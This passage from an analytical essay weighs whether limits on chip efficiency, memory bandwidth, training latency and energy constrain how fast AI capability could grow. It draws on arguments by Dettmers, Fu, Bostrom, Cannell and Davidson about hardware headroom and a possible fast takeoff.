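FLOP per joule measures arithmetic, which Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks no longer limits computers. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that smaller transistors keep making calculation more efficient, while the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. His example is caches, the small memories close to a processor's arithmetic circuits. A chip's caches all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data has farther to travel. Memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Dettmers says a chip that performs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 200 times as many as Rubin at 4 bits, would be easy to build, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

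Dettmers believes that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have added features that each bring a gain only once, such as circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He thinks that going below 4 bits would bring only trade-offs, and that improvements to whole racks of chips would run out in 2026 or 2027. Steady improvement in AI has required exponentially more computing. Better chips used to make that growth affordable, and without them he expected scaling to last only one or two more years.

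Dan Fu, a vice president at the AI company Together AI, answered a week later in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to the company's summary, *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and that running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Better software could recover much of the unused speed, and training with 4-bit numbers would add to the gain. Fu also points out that the models of 2025 were trained on older chips, so they did not yet show the effect of the newest ones.

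The 20% figure is consistent with Dettmers's argument, since chips that wait for data would also run well below their peak. It also shows that training could be faster if programmers can shorten the wait. But even a perfect program would make training only five times as fast, and that speedup could happen only once.

Rubin's efficiency mostly supports Dettmers. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers makes a Rubin site about 12 times as efficient, while its 16-bit efficiency is close to the H100's. The power used by the rest of the site hides some progress, but far less than a factor of 12. Fu was also right about 4-bit training. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that on Blackwell, Rubin's predecessor, training was 1.9 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, and running a model was up to 3 times as fast, with little loss of accuracy.

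The claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018 is too strong. The chip Carlsmith listed in 2020 performed about 10¹⁴ operations per second for $10,000. An H100 cost $30,000 in August 2023 and performed about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, more than three times as many per dollar. That improvement was slow by the standards of the 1990s.

Dettmers also suspected that the models themselves were reaching a plateau, but results from 2026 count against this. When the ARC Prize Foundation released its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March, people could solve all of its environments and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

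Better chips alone probably don't explain such a rise in eight months. Companies can also improve their software and training methods or buy more chips, so models can advance quickly while each chip barely improves. The ARC-AGI-3 result is therefore evidence against a plateau in capability, but not against Dettmers's claims about GPUs. His forecast for scaling can't be judged yet, because the two years he allowed run until the end of 2027.

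### The latency limit on training runs

Buying more chips also has a limit, because part of training has to happen in sequence. The chips must process one batch of data and adjust the model before they begin the next batch. Within each batch, the data passes through the network's layers one after another, and the corrections pass back the same way. A company can do more training in the same time by dividing each step among more chips, but each chip then has less to calculate and spends more of its time exchanging results with the others. Eventually latency, the time a signal takes to travel between parts of the system, keeps the steps from getting any shorter.

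In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated where this happens for a three-month training run. With H100 chips and the usual networks, the chips start to spend a smaller share of their time computing at about 10²⁸ FLOP. The best connections then on sale between groups of chips would raise that threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP. Latency makes runs larger than about 10³¹ FLOP impossible, however many chips a company buys. In Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the first and last thresholds are twice as high.

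In November 2024, 10²⁸ FLOP, the level where chips start to lose time, was about 100 times the largest training run to date, and the largest runs were growing 4.2-fold per year. If that rate has held, the largest run of late 2026 is around 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a sixth of that level and several thousand times smaller than the final barrier. Based on NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt Rubin site running for three months at 20% of its 8-bit peak would perform about 10²⁷ FLOP, so a one-gigawatt site could reach 10²⁸.

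Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that better hardware could raise the limit by perhaps two orders of magnitude. After that, developers would have to change how models learn, by using larger batches or networks with fewer but wider layers. Either change would mean fewer sequential steps and let more chips work at once, but nobody knows how far developers can take this before the models learn less well.

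Energy would allow far larger runs than latency does. Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at the efficiency limit they estimate could perform about 10³⁵ FLOP in a year on as much energy as the world used in 2021. That is 10,000 times the latency barrier for a three-month run. But the latency barrier applies only to a single training run. Copies of a finished model can work separately, and researchers can run many smaller experiments in parallel, without every chip waiting for all the others.

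## The argument that headroom makes a fast takeoff possible

The case for a fast takeoff starts from the fact that copies of a finished model can also do AI research. In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how long it would take to get from human-level AI to a system far more capable than all of humanity combined. He calls the takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. He considers a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

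### Effort and resistance

Bostrom builds his analysis on one equation:

rate of improvement = effort applied / resistance to improvement

He calls the effort "optimization power", meaning design work weighted by its quality, and the resistance "recalcitrance". He calls the equation qualitative, since he has not specified how to measure intelligence, effort or resistance. The equation can't predict a date, but it shows that takeoff could be fast either because a lot of effort goes into improving AI or because AI is easy to improve.

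At first, people supply nearly all the effort to improve a system, and they will probably supply more once it looks promising. At some point the system reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. From then on, each gain in ability adds to the effort that goes into the next gain. If resistance to improvement stays constant, capability grows exponentially.

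Bostrom also works through a more explosive case. Suppose that people apply a constant effort c and that an AI's capability I doubles every 18 months. For a constant effort to produce steady doublings, resistance has to fall as capability rises, so he sets it to 1/I. Once the AI adds its own effort, the equation becomes

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

At the crossover, I equals c, so the total effort is twice what it was. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 18 months. In the equation, capability then goes to infinity. Bostrom notes that in reality resistance would rise as the system approached physical limits, if not sooner. He offers the case only as an illustration, and its speed depends heavily on the assumption that AI keeps getting easier to improve.

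One reason Bostrom gives for low resistance is a *hardware overhang*, meaning that when the right software arrives, there may already be enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. If the first human-level AI ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy enough machines to scale it up thousands of times. He added that this would not work if the AI came from a large project that already used expensive supercomputers, which is how AI has developed. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell points out that a developer who trains on one of the world's largest computers can't rent or hack one thousands of times larger, because it probably doesn't exist.

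A smaller overhang remains, because the chips that trained a model can then run copies of it. Cannell estimates that a brain-sized network on 2021 GPUs would use about a kilowatt per copy, so a 100-megawatt site could run 100,000 copies. Bostrom also thought an AI might improve quickly by reading the internet once it could understand the text. Today's language models do much of that reading during training, so most of this gain has already happened.

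Physical headroom plays only a modest part in this account. As long as chips are far from the limits, there is room to improve them, which removes one reason for resistance to rise early. But headroom doesn't add to the effort put into improvement. It also doesn't guarantee that resistance stays low, because wires and memory can make chips hard to improve long before they reach a physical limit. The hardware overhang doesn't depend on headroom, since it consists of chips already built.

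### Does takeoff speed depend on the brain's efficiency?

*Brain Efficiency* ties takeoff speed to headroom more directly. Cannell argues that if the brain is about six orders of magnitude below the practical limits on energy efficiency, chips that match the brain can still improve by that factor. This would take about two decades at current rates, but self-improving AI might do it much faster. If the brain is already near the limits, as Cannell thinks, AI will reach human level only when chips have little room left to improve, and takeoff will be slower.

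Cannell's argument assumes that AI reaches human level at about the time chips become as efficient as the brain. A commenter on the article replied that human-level AI depends on software, and that developers would be willing to run it on banks of GPUs drawing hundreds of kilowatts. Cannell agreed that knowledge is the main thing missing. He estimated that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could already train a brain-sized model on about 1,000 GPUs.

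At a kilowatt per copy, that model would use a hundred times the 10 watts that Cannell attributes to the brain. By his figures, chips could still become a hundred times more efficient after AI reached human level, even if the brain were exactly at the limit, though they would probably have to be built more like the brain.

Energy is also cheap compared with wages. Cannell put the yearly cost per copy at about $2,000 for power and cooling and $5,000 to $20,000 for hardware rental. Another commenter compared AI with planes, which fly less far per calorie than birds but are much faster and burn cheap fuel. The commenter also noted that adding a second GPU to a computer is easy, while adding a second brain to a person is basically impossible.

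Cannell accepted that the cost of energy would probably not hold back the first human-level AI. He still expects energy to slow a takeoff, because the world's power supply could not support much more artificial thinking than humanity's brains already do. But that limit is equivalent to billions of human minds, and takeoff would be well under way before AI reached it.

### How the distance to a limit affects speed

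A simple calculation shows when headroom matters for speed. It is an illustration, not a forecast. A millionfold improvement takes about 20 doublings, and a 200-fold improvement, the room that Ho and colleagues estimate for current chip technology, takes fewer than 8. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| Time for each later doubling | 200-fold headroom lasts | Millionfold headroom lasts |
|---|---|---|
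| One year | under 8 years | 20 years |
| 80% as long as the one before | 4.1 years | 4.9 years |
| 125% as long as the one before | 18 years | about 340 years |

The distance to the limit determines how long steady progress lasts, which is the kind Moravec expected past human level, but it has little effect on the timing if each doubling is faster than the last. In the accelerating case, after about four years a doubling takes two and a half months, and the remaining factor of 5,000 takes another ten months. The difference is even smaller under Bostrom's explosive equation. If growth stopped at the limit, a system with 200-fold headroom would reach it 17.9 months after the crossover, and one with millionfold headroom would take about four days longer.

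So when progress accelerates, the limit mostly determines how far it goes rather than how soon it becomes fast. This weakens Cannell's inference from an efficient brain to a slow takeoff, because with little headroom, takeoff might be just as quick but end earlier, possibly before it produced a superintelligence. If progress slows down, a distant limit hardly matters, because nobody would reach it for centuries.

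### Room for improvement beyond chips

AI could improve more than chips. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops, in which AI writes better software, designs better chips, or uses robots to build more chips. They estimate how far each loop could raise effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

| What improves | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
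|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 13 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 19 |
| Chip production, using energy on Earth | 5 | 24 |
| Chip production, using all the sun's output | 9 more | 33 |

The figure for chip technology is roughly the distance to the Landauer limit. For production, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%. They also assumed that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures today. Capturing everything the sun emits would multiply that by another billion.

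Software has more room to improve than any other single feedback loop on Earth, but the estimate of that room has the weakest basis in physics. Davidson and colleagues start from the computation in a human lifetime of learning, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, gives the same total over 30 years. Davidson and colleagues then assumed that GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, because they expected the jump from GPT-4 to be as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If an operation is as useful in the model as in the brain, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, and software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

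They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain itself. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them less than well-chosen data would. Evolution also found the brain's way of learning by blind search, within biological constraints. The total is between 9 and 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

The GPT-6 generation has since arrived, and 10²⁹ FLOP was probably much too high an estimate of its training compute. If training runs have kept to their growth trend, the largest run of late 2026 used about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a fiftieth of that estimate. Using the lower figure reduces the middle estimate for software from 13 orders of magnitude to about 11. The figure for human learning is even less certain, because Carlsmith's main range would move it by two orders of magnitude in either direction.

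Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and warn that they have less confidence in its methods and conclusions. Davidson and Houlden (2025) later simulated many possible takeoffs in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* In the discussion of that paper, one of its authors explained that the limits on software came from interviews with various people, who guessed how far efficiency could rise above the brain's level. The author called these estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that the simulation should have used a much wider range, with more weight on very dramatic takeoffs. A wider range could also put more weight on takeoffs that reach the limits early.

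Cannell doubts that anyone will suddenly find software many orders of magnitude better. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that evolution searched for circuits for intelligence over hundreds of millions of years and repeatedly found similar solutions, which AI researchers have now rediscovered. He also notes that video game programmers never needed decades to find out what a new generation of hardware could do. But he estimates that training a human-level AI takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest runs of late 2026 probably use 20 to 2,000 times that much. Unless today's models are already well past human level, their software is some way short of the efficiency he thinks possible.

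### Diminishing returns

Even where there is room to improve, improvement may take more resources than are available. Dettmers argues that in every field linear progress needs exponential resources, so each further step of the same size takes several times as many resources as the one before. In a mature field, most new ideas refine old ones and add little. He gives the example of particle physics, where experiments costing billions of dollars have not explained dark matter. An AI that improved itself would also need exponentially more resources, so he expects it to fill gaps in what AI can already do rather than improve at a runaway pace.

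It is plausible that each improvement will take more resources than the last, but this doesn't rule out a runaway effect, because a self-improving AI's ability to do research rises too. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of effective compute doubles the amount of research they can do in a year. If each doubling also takes 1.6 times as much research as the one before, it takes 1.6/2, or 80%, as long. This is the accelerating case in the table of doubling times. The twentieth doubling would need about 7,600 times as much research as the first, an exponential increase of the kind Dettmers describes, but by then the AI systems would be doing research more than 500,000 times as fast.

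If each doubling took 2.5 times as much research as the last, progress would slow down, as in the table's last row. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is a factor of two, and only evidence about real research can show whether AI is above or below it. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) read the evidence as suggesting that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research.

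The weakest assumption in this calculation is that twice the effective compute means twice the research. Researchers also have to run experiments, which take time and chips. If experiments take half of a project's time, even infinitely fast researchers could only double its pace. *TastyBench*, a project to measure how well language models judge research, argues that choosing the right experiments reduces this problem, because a researcher with good judgment learns more from the same compute.

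Measuring whether AI systems have this judgment is hard because experts disagree about which research is promising. For TASTE, a test of research judgment, the AI company Anthropic collected experienced AI safety researchers' preferences for one proposal over another in 92 pairs of research proposals. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with those preferences 77% of the time. A model could also match the experts' choices and still be wrong about which experiments would work.

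### Why hardware improves more slowly than software

A researcher can test a new training method on existing chips. To test a new chip, engineers have to manufacture it, and it adds little to the world's computing power until factories produce it in large numbers. According to Cannell, new GPUs take months or years to arrive. Bostrom also expected new factories and better chip technology to take several years, though he thought a superintelligence would shorten this drastically. The commenter who told Cannell that human-level AI depends on software left better chips out of their account of a fast takeoff because of this delay. They expected better code, more training and more of the existing chips to matter sooner.

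This delay affects the parts of Davidson and colleagues' budget that rest most firmly on physics. Energy would allow chip production to grow by 14 orders of magnitude, but each doubling requires about twice as much power and more chip factories. Software can improve without more power or factories, but nobody knows by how much.

Improving software also takes time, because an AI that redesigns its learning method has to train the new version. Cannell calculated in 2023 that all the world's high-end GPUs, fewer than a million, could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP per day. If a human-level AI took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the next level took ten times as much, training the next level would take all of those GPUs ten days. He concluded that a takeoff within hours or days was possible but unlikely.

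Computing power has grown so much since then that a single 100-megawatt Rubin site has a peak speed, at 8-bit precision, of about 60% of Cannell's figure for the whole world. But training runs have grown too. A one-gigawatt Rubin site running at 20% of its peak would need about 17 days to perform 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In the accelerating example, the twentieth doubling takes only five days, which would be too short if every doubling required a new training run of that size. Under this constraint, takeoff could still take months, but is very unlikely to take only days.

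Developers can improve a finished model without a full training run, by giving it additional training or finding better ways for it to use computing power while it works on a problem. Davidson and colleagues count both as software progress, but their 13 orders of magnitude cover only the efficiency of training, so these gains would be in addition to that figure.
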